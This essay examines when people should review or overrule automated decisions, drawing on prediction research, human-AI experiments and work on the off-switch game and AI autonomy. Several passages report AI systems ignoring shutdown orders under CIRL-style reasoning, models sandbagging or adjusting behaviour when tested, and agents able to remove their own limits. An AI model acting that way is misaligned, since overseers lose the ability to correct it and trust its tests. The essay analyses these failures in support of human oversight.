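In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone.

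The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction in a 1954 book. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in her head, while statistical prediction combines them using a fixed rule, which can be an equation, a table or a computer program. The rule did at least as well as the person in every comparison.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies comparing clinicians with a rule, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis and job training to parole violations and bankruptcies. They counted one side as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The rule did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. In most studies the clinicians had all the information the rule used, and more. Neither experience nor extra training made much difference.

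Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that rules were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the argument that an official would judge the roofer more accurately if she met him.

In some of these studies, people still made the judgments that a formula then combined. In 1941 Wittman tested a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored each patient on 30 items, many of them vague and impressionistic, and a formula added up the scores. The scale correctly identified about 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified about 52%. The raters' impressions were useful, but the formula combined them better than the psychiatrists did. In the benefit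 claim, a person had to notice the roofer's trouble with sitting, but people tend to be bad at deciding how much that should count against the agency doctor's opinion.

Grove and Meehl think that using both methods as a compromise evades the problem. If the formula would refuse a claim and the official would grant it, the agency can follow only one of them. The compromise therefore works only if someone can tell which one to follow.

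### When review reduces errors

Suppose the system decides every claim and an official then reviews the decision. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The official corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also overturns a share *f* of the decisions that were right. The error rate after review is:

*e* − *d·e* + *f*·(1 − *e*)

Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if *d·e* is greater than *f*·(1 − *e*).

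In the example, the system makes 80 errors and 920 correct decisions. If the official corrects 30% of the errors, she removes 24, but if she also overturns 5% of the correct decisions, she adds 46. The agency then has 102 errors, compared with 80 if nobody had reviewed the decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | – | – | 120 |
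| System alone | – | – | 80 |
| Officials review every decision | 24 | 46 | 102 |
| Officials review 200 flagged decisions | 18 | 7 | 69 |

The official in this example is fairly careful, since she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, so she would have to be more than 11.5 times as likely for her review to reduce errors. If a better system made only 20 errors, that figure would rise to 49. Improving the system thus makes general review harder to justify, even if the official is just as careful as before. She may also become less careful, because people check less closely when they rarely find errors.

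An agency could easily miss this problem. Its old procedure produced 120 errors and its new one produces 102, so a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement. Only a comparison with the system alone would reveal that the reviews were adding errors.

### Choosing which claims to review

Now suppose the system flags 200 claims as doubtful, and these contain 60 of its 80 errors. If the official reviews only these claims, at the same rates as before, she corrects 18 errors and overturns 7 correct decisions, which leaves 69 errors. This is the best result in the table, although she reviews only a fifth of the claims. The other 800 claims contain 20 errors, and reviewing them would have corrected 6 errors and added 39.

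The gain depends on how well the system identifies its own likely mistakes. If it flagged 200 claims at random, they would contain about 16 errors, and review would leave about 84 errors in total. Doubtful claims are probably harder for officials too, so the official might overturn more than 5% of the correct decisions among them. She would still reduce errors if she overturned fewer than 18 of the 140 correct decisions, or about 13%.

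The simplest way to flag claims is to pass on those about which the system is least confident. This ignores how good the official is at the same claims. A method called **learning to defer** takes her ability into account. Developers collect past claims for which they know both the right answer and what officials decided. They then train the system either to decide a claim or to pass it on. During training, the system incurs a penalty when it decides a claim wrongly. When it passes a claim on, it incurs the same penalty if the official got that claim wrong, plus a small charge for her time. The lowest total penalty comes from passing on a claim only when:

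official's chance of error + charge for her time < system's chance of error

Referring cases to people when they are less likely to be wrong than the system can give different results from referring cases when the system's confidence is low. Suppose an agency's system is wrong about 30% of claims that involve a rare illness, but officials are wrong about 40% of them. The system should decide those claims despite its low confidence, unless the agency can find a specialist. If the system is wrong about 10% of claims that depend on a handwritten letter and officials are wrong about 4%, it should refer them to officials, even though its confidence is fairly high.

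Learning to defer needs records of the right answers, established independently of both the system and the official, and many agencies lack them. Its estimates of officials' ability can also go out of date. An official who used to see every kind of claim may decide differently after months of seeing only difficult ones.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

So far every error has counted the same. But a disabled man can lose his home if the agency wrongly refuses his claim, while a wrongful award costs the public some money. Suppose the agency regards a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful award.

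Suppose the system refuses 410 of the 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and grants 590, 30 of them wrongly. Officials review only the refusals, again correcting 30% of errors and overturning 5% of correct decisions. They grant the benefit to 15 people who qualify and 18 who do not. Total errors rise from 80 to 83, but if each wrongful award counts as 1 and each wrongful refusal as 5, total harm falls from 280 to 223.

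When the two kinds of error do unequal harm, reviewing refusals is worthwhile if *d·e* times the harm of a wrongful refusal exceeds *f*·(1 − *e*) times the harm of a wrongful award, where *e* is now the error rate among refusals. Here that is true whenever a wrongful refusal is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a wrongful award. Reviewing the awards as well would be a mistake, because officials would stop 9 wrongful awards but create 28 wrongful refusals. Letting the system grant claims by itself but send refusals to an official can therefore be justified by the harm it prevents, even if it produces slightly more errors.

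The agency could also build the harm from each kind of error into the system. If wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly granting one, refusal does less expected harm only when the chance that the claimant qualifies is below one in six. Data can help estimate that chance, but the five-to-one ratio is a moral and political judgment.

### Experiments with people and AI together

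*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system each did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores vary.

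People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as granting or refusing a claim. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

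In two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people and the AI together scored 69%, lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81%, and together they scored 90%. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference lay in how well people could tell its mistakes from its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

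These results concern systems several generations older than today's, but newer systems would not necessarily make better partners. Combinations gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where combinations lost. A better reason for caution is that over 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to establish the average gain of 0.22 that they showed. Results also varied so much between experiments that the overall average is a poor guide to any particular office.

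Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the analysis told any participants the correct answers. When participants were told, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than whichever was better alone, though the estimate was uncertain.

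The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31, and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30. This makes sense, because someone who never learns the right answer cannot tell a sound explanation from a plausible one. But only 24 of the 370 measured effects involved both explanations and feedback. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues accept that new experiments are needed to show cause and effect.

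Benefits officials work in conditions closer to those of the experiments without feedback, because an official who refuses a claim may never hear what happened to the claimant. Before relying on officials' reviews, the agency could compare officials, the system and the two together on the same claims, as Vaccaro recommends to organisations in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It could also use those claims, with their correct answers, to train officials.

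### Radiologists with an AI second opinion

Good advice can fail to improve decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists. But the radiologists performed about the same on average whether or not they saw its predictions, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

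The radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI, but they gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overestimated how independent its predictions were from their own assessments. For example, if a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI then gives a raised probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow, she may count that evidence twice and become too confident. Moehring concludes that a slightly weaker AI might help more if it relied on information the radiologist did not already have.

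*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI too little weight, in an experiment where the advice came in words instead of probabilities. It cites related work in which AI helped less able participants most, and in which the benefit to people of equal ability depended on how well they knew their own ability. For example, an official who wrongly thinks she is good at assessing back injuries will overrule the system when she should defer to it.

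Hospitals use these systems for years, much longer than the hours an experiment lasts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs while a hospital system introduced AI. Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year but only 12% by the second. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

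The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned the software was usually right, or that they stopped checking it properly. In the formula, overturning fewer decisions lowers both *f* and *d*, and the figures do not show which fell more. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled. This is reassuring, but the study only describes what happened, so it cannot show what the software caused.

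Some medical studies have found gains from combining people and machines. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and the AI each became more accurate with the other's support, and better at judging how likely they were to be right. Improving on one's own accuracy is easier than beating the better of the two working alone, but the study also tested an arrangement that most experiments leave out, in which a person advises and the machine decides.

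Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a breast cancer screening study by Leibig and colleagues, in which radiologists and AI together did better than either alone. The software decided the scans it could classify with confidence and referred the rest to a radiologist. Moehring recommends a similar division, with people concentrating on the harder cases. Having officials review only the 200 doubtful claims follows the same principle.

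### Diagnosis by language models

Language models have since given doctors more general help. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises three studies that tested doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. Two of the studies, with 50 and 92 doctors, used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third, with 20 doctors, used a version of Google's PaLM 2.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
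|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on 6 written cases (50 doctors) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing treatment in 5 written cases (92 doctors) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing up to ten possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases (20 doctors) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In each study, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone, though the second difference was negligible in the treatment study. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern where AI outperformed people. The cases were tidy written summaries, which suit a language model better than a busy ward would.

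The studies from 2026 in the same summary mostly compared AI with doctors instead of testing them together. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 real emergency patients. The model gave the right diagnosis, or one close to it, in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time. Ferber and colleagues had AI agents request procedures and make diagnoses using simulated emergency records. On 311 cases, the agents were right 87.8% of the time and doctors 78.1%. The agents also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for doctors.

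Microsoft tested the same skill on harder cases in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI saw only the first two or three sentences of each case, then could ask questions and order tests until ready to commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full file released each finding only when asked for it. If the published case did not mention a test they ordered, the model invented a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

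Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely illnesses, another looks for evidence against the top one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

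The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Another language model marked the answers, which could have favoured the AI, but when doctors checked a sample of its marks in the earlier version, they disagreed with only five, four of them because they thought it too strict. A bigger limitation is that the doctors in the study were generalists working alone, while in practice a generalist with a baffling patient would call a specialist. The study also did not measure whether patients would have recovered.

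Even so, the result weakens the case for having a generalist check every diagnosis. The system was right about five times as often as it was wrong on the hard cases. For the review to improve accuracy, a doctor would have to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one. A generalist who solves 36% of such cases may well not meet that standard, though a specialist might.

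Microsoft plans to test the system next on patients in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. This would show whether the system or the doctors do better with real patients, but researchers would also have to test the two together to learn whether doctors should review its assessments.

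### What error rates leave out

All these comparisons require knowing the right answer, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone finds out. Burgess could study only prisoners whom the parole board had released, so he could not tell how the others would have behaved. A bank likewise never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

The benefits agency learns about wrongful refusals mainly from people who appeal. Suppose that, of the 50 people it wrongly refused, 10 appeal and win. Its records will show 10 mistakes in 410 refusals, or about 2%, when the true figure is 12%. If the sickest claimants are the least able to appeal, a system trained on those records will wrongly predict that people like them rarely qualify. The agency could correct for this by having a panel examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.

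Hospitals have the same problem. In the study of lung scans, only 3.8% of patients whose first scan used AI had another within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not report, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

People can also disagree about what the right answer is. In the benefit claim, a developer could train the system to predict what an experienced official would decide, whether a tribunal would uphold the refusal, or whether the claimant would hold a job a year later. A tribunal might consider a man fit for desk work, but he might still find no employer willing to let him stand up every twenty minutes. The system's error rate would therefore depend on which target the agency chose, and more data would not show which target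 was right.

Even in medical diagnosis, people can choose what to measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study published in April 2026 that tested 21 language models on 29 cases. Every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did badly at listing the illnesses a doctor should consider before reaching it. A hospital that counted only final diagnoses would rate the models much higher than one that wanted help early on, when missing a possible illness can delay the right test.

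An average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 8% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only about three creditworthy applicants in a million. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, all five will refuse 8 in every 100, although no lender has become less accurate. Human lenders' mistakes are never fully independent either, because they share prejudices and read the same credit files, but a common model can remove the remaining variation.

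One advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can fix a fault everywhere. But somebody has to notice the fault first, which is harder when every lender gives the same answer. Appeals within one agency raise a similar problem. If the system misread the physiotherapist's remark when it refused the roofer's claim, it will probably misread it again, so the agency should give his appeal to an official, or at least to a system that does not share its weaknesses.

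## How much discretion to grant, and when the machine should ask

An agency can decide in advance that an official will hear every appeal, but it cannot write a rule for every choice that comes up as a system works through a 140-page file, such as whether to query an illegible date with the hospital or carry on without it. The agency has to leave some of these choices to the system's discretion and have it ask about the rest. Asking about everything wastes the time automation was supposed to save, but if the system never asks, officials have to discover its mistakes afterwards.

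### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to work out when a machine should let a person decide. A robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

"The Off-Switch Game" examines why a capable machine would let anyone switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even without a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making the machine uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence that its planned action was a bad idea.

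Suppose a woman's AI agent finds a cheap flight that the airline will not refund. The agent estimates a 70% chance that she wants it, which would make buying it worth +10 to her, and a 30% chance that she cannot travel that day, which would make it worth −20. If she always answers correctly, the average values of the agent's options are:

- **Buy:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Ask:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

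Asking has an expected value 6 higher than buying the flight outright, because she rejects it when it would be a mistake, and 7 higher than doing nothing, because she accepts it when she wants it. With a reliable person and no downside to asking, neither difference can be negative, so deferring to her is never worse on average, however confident the machine is. Asking helps because her answer depends on what the flight is worth to her. Waiting to see whether lightning cuts the power would not help, because a lightning strike has nothing to do with the flight's worth.

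If she gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, she turns down some flights she wanted, an average loss of 7*q*, and approves some she did not want, an average loss of another 6*q*. Asking is then worth 7 − 13*q*, which is better than buying without asking only if *q* is below 6/13, or about 46%.

That threshold seems generous, since someone who is wrong 46% of the time is barely better than a coin toss. But the threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

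| Chance that the flight is a mistake | Value of buying | Value of asking a reliable person | Error rate at which asking stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Asking also takes up her time and may let the fare expire. If the resulting loss is *c*, the agent in the original example should ask only when *c* is less than 6 − 13*q*. With a 10% error rate, asking is worthwhile if *c* is below 4.7. When the agent is 99% sure, even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.2. This is the same test as for officials reviewing claims, with the loss from asking added.

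A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, so asking them about serious matters is more worthwhile. They also accept that some people should not have the final say. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not have an off switch that the child can use, because the car's task is clear and the child could not judge whether something had gone wrong.

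### When deference fails

The argument depends on the machine being uncertain to the right degree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. In their simulations, making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justified increased its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

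Overconfidence can come from a mistake in how the machine represents human preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that such mistakes can remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of an assistant that is certain its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the assistant concludes that he cannot admit he loves vanilla.

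A machine can also have good reason to doubt what a person tells it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always correct. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer might mislead Rob because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, or because Rob mishears her.

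Neth agrees that it can be sensible for a machine to overrule a person who is probably wrong, if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying what a machine should pursue. If the machine's willingness to stop depends on its initial beliefs about people's preferences, its designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

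This objection defeats the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but uncertainty can still help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, in its model, when people are not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty alone is not enough. A machine that usually defers may be good enough for booking hotels, but it would not be good enough for one of Neth's other examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

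### What each side knows

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person may do better by not asking.

In their example, a woman wants her AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

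| Her computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and approve when she has the new one, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and asks only about code for the new system, which could crash her computer.

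Her permission was worth less than it might have been because she did not know which code the assistant had. If it could tell her, she could approve only the matching code, which would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision alone. The effects of partial communication are less predictable, and it can even make the machine defer less often under the best joint policy.

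A benefits system that asks an official only "Refuse this claim?" puts her in the same position as the woman with the unknown code. Her answer has value only if the system shows her the physiotherapist's remark, the agency doctor's opinion and how it weighed them. If an agency cannot present this information in a way she can use, adding an approval step may accomplish little.

### The cost of asking again and again

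A real assistant also makes many decisions, while the off-switch game has only one. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a machine with 100 turns and two actions, one worth −1 each turn and the other worth +1. The machine proposes the harmful action, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one turn, the machine would have no reason to refuse. With 99 turns left, it can do more good by staying on and proposing the other action, so it ignores the order.

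The post suggests letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the work. The machine can then propose something else, and it no longer has a reason to interpret a shutdown order as only a rejection of the proposal. An official should likewise have separate ways to reject a draft letter and to shut down the system.

Answering repeated questions also becomes a burden. The post describes a household robot that, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, asks whether it should shut off. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but he would soon stop using it. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure would be more useful, provided its confidence matches how often it is right.

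*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking a question from the cost of the person stepping in. In a simple case, the machine should ask only if:

chance that the person would need to step in × (harm avoided − cost of stepping in) > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong action would do 100 units of harm, correcting it would burden an official by 10 units, and asking her would burden her by 1. The system should ask whenever the chance that she would need to intervene is above about 1.1%. If the harm were only 20 units, the threshold would be 10%. Using a single confidence threshold for every decision would therefore make the system ask too often about small matters or too rarely about large ones.

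### Ranking deference above the task

All these calculations put deference on the same scale as the benefits of acting, so a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this by giving a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, five objectives in a strict order. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings and, last, doing the task. In the benefits office, no number of completed claims would compensate for ignoring an instruction to stop.

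This approach depends less on the machine's uncertainty, which helps if the machine is overconfident. But the agent still has to learn what counts as deference, and if it learns this imperfectly, the paper proves only that the chance of a violation is limited, not that it is zero. Someone also has to decide whose instructions count. If a hacker can give the order to stop, or a manager can order the system to refuse valid claims, obedience will not protect the roofer.

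The off-switch game includes only one human and a robot that tries to serve her interests, so it leaves out the roofer. A system that defers perfectly to the agency, like a loyal surrogate, may still treat him unfairly. The game helps explain when a machine should consult its principal, but other people's rights must limit what the principal may approve.

### Matching discretion to the task

An agency rarely has numbers as neat as +10 and −20. It can still examine the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, list features that should affect how someone delegates. Four are especially useful for setting limits:

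- **Criticality** is how important the task is and how serious the consequences of failure would be.
- **Verifiability** is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. A mathematical proof may be easy to check by computer, while open-ended research is not.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects. A person can delete a drafted email but cannot recall one that the recipient has read.
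- **Subjectivity** is how far success depends on preference instead of fact, as it does when someone commissions a logo.

These features correspond to parts of the earlier calculation. High criticality and low reversibility increase the loss from a wrong action. Low verifiability makes a person's answer less reliable or harder to produce. High subjectivity makes it harder for the machine to know what its principal wants.

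The ratings in this table are one plausible way of applying the features to the roofer's claim.

| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Subjectivity | Reasonable discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the file by date | Low | High | High | Low | Act without asking |
| Request a missing hospital letter | Low | High | Medium | Low | Act and keep a record |
| Grant the benefit | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Grant clear claims, with random checks |
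| Refuse the benefit | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Recommend, and let an official decide |

Reversibility needs particular care, because correcting an official record may not undo the harm. The agency can withdraw a refusal and pay the arrears, but this will not get the roofer his home back if he has lost it in the meantime. If the agency continued his payments until an appeal, its refusals would be more reversible, and it could safely give the system more discretion. How much discretion a machine should have can therefore depend on how an institution treats people after a mistake.

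When a system's answer is hard to verify, there is as much reason to doubt that an official's approval will catch mistakes as there is to distrust the answer itself. Tomašev and colleagues say that such tasks need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. They add that for some critical tasks, thorough monitoring may make AI more expensive than a human. In those cases, the agency should leave the task with its staff instead of adding a cheap approval step.

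Subjective tasks usually require repeated feedback, but who should give it depends on the decision. A company's managers can choose a logo because they like it, but an official must apply the legal meaning of "regular work" whatever her own preference, because the roofer is entitled to that. If the law is unclear, a system that asks for her preference in each case would only help her make inconsistent decisions faster. It should refer the question to someone with authority to settle the rule.

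Fixed limits miss cases that look ordinary but aren't. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it refers to the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. Current AI systems have a wide zone, since they generally comply unless a request breaks a clear safety rule. When work passes along a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can spread because none of them questions it. For example, an intake agent might shorten "cannot sit for more than twenty minutes" to "some difficulty sitting", and the agent that scores the claim would have no reason to object.

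Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. This is sensible but hard to achieve, because AI models tend to be overconfident, and a tendency to please can keep them from challenging a request. An agency therefore also needs rules that do not depend on the system's confidence, such as referring every claim in which two medical reports disagree.

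### Graduated and certified autonomy

An agency may not know how well its limits on a system work until it has used the system. Under graduated autonomy, it starts with narrow permissions and widens them as it gains evidence that the system operates safely. The benefits system might spend three months recommending decisions, then grant simple claims by itself, and later handle more complicated ones.

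Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. A graduated scheme would need several of them. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Validated deployment requires evidence before the agent starts work, runtime assurance requires checks while it is running, and interruptibility requires a way to stop it. The consensus also recommends a cautious, graduated rollout, modelled on clinical trials, for products that might affect users' mental health. Clinical trials are a useful model because they have conditions for stopping as well as for expanding, and an agency should be as ready to withdraw permissions as to add them.

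Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will not exceed that level. The certifier, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate before working with the agent.

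The certificate would apply only to a particular agent in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool, such as one that could change a database, or moving the agent to a different environment. This is a strength of the proposal, because such changes can make past evidence misleading. Minor updates could go through a faster review.

A cap on autonomy does not necessarily limit harm, though. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to make money may be about as risky as one that can do so by itself. A certificate for the benefits system should therefore state which decisions the system may make and about whom, as well as how often it must involve its user.

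### Whether a good record earns more freedom

The reasoning behind graduated autonomy is familiar from how people treat new employees. It works only if success at one stage predicts success at the next. Suppose the benefits system has decided 3,000 randomly chosen claims and a reliable panel has found no mistakes. This would be strong evidence that its overall error rate is below about 0.1%. But if only 30 of those claims involved a rare illness, the same record is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% for that illness. (Both limits use the usual 95% confidence level.)

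The evidence is even weaker if the system passes difficult claims to officials. Its record would then cover only the claims it classed as easy, and 3,000 successes would be almost no evidence of how it would decide the rest. The system's success can also change the applications it receives. Once claimants' advisers learn which phrases lead to automatic approval, more applications will contain them.

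A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that remain reliable even then, because a model might hide dangerous abilities or aims that differ from its developer's. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed or adjusted their behaviour to pass. An agency that grants freedom based on tests alone could therefore give more of it to a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test.

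These problems are reasons to make earned autonomy more specific, not to give up on it. The agency could keep a separate record of the system's performance on each type of claim. On hard claims, the system could make provisional decisions while officials continue to make the actual ones, and a panel could then compare both sets of decisions with the right answers. If the developer replaced the underlying model, the new version would need its own record. But some disasters are too rare for any record to rule out, and waiting for enough examples would mean allowing them to happen. For those, the agency needs to limit the system's autonomy however well it has performed.

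### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers want such a limit for AI agents in general. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control to an agent. They worry most about safety, because safety failures can kill people and damage other things people value. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits people set in advance.

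The argument against full autonomy is strongest where it concerns correcting mistakes. Designers cannot foresee every mistake, so people need to be able to intervene when something unexpected happens. An agent that can rewrite the steps it follows could remove the limits that would have contained a mistake. People would also lose little by withholding full autonomy, since an agent can do most useful work within fixed permissions.

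Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of their highest level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two situations that might justify it. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is a task so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The second exception needs more support, because even if people usually make the result worse, it does not follow that they should be unable to stop a disaster. Feng and colleagues' own definition of the highest level includes an emergency off switch.

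Another reply is that rising risk alone cannot justify a ban. Driving faster is more dangerous, but societies set speed limits instead of forbidding cars. Human control also has risks, as the benefits officials' mistakes show. This is a good answer to anyone who would forbid all unattended operation, but a weaker one to Mitchell and colleagues, because a speed limit is itself a constraint that the driver cannot rewrite.

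Their position is therefore most convincing as a rule that agents acting in the outside world must have limits they cannot remove. That rule would still permit a system to grant thousands of simple claims overnight, if the agency controls the system's permissions and can stop it. Tomašev and colleagues add that a fully autonomous agent would have to make moral decisions. They think people may never choose to allow this, given how poorly current agents handle such decisions.

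### Developers' rules for a model's initiative

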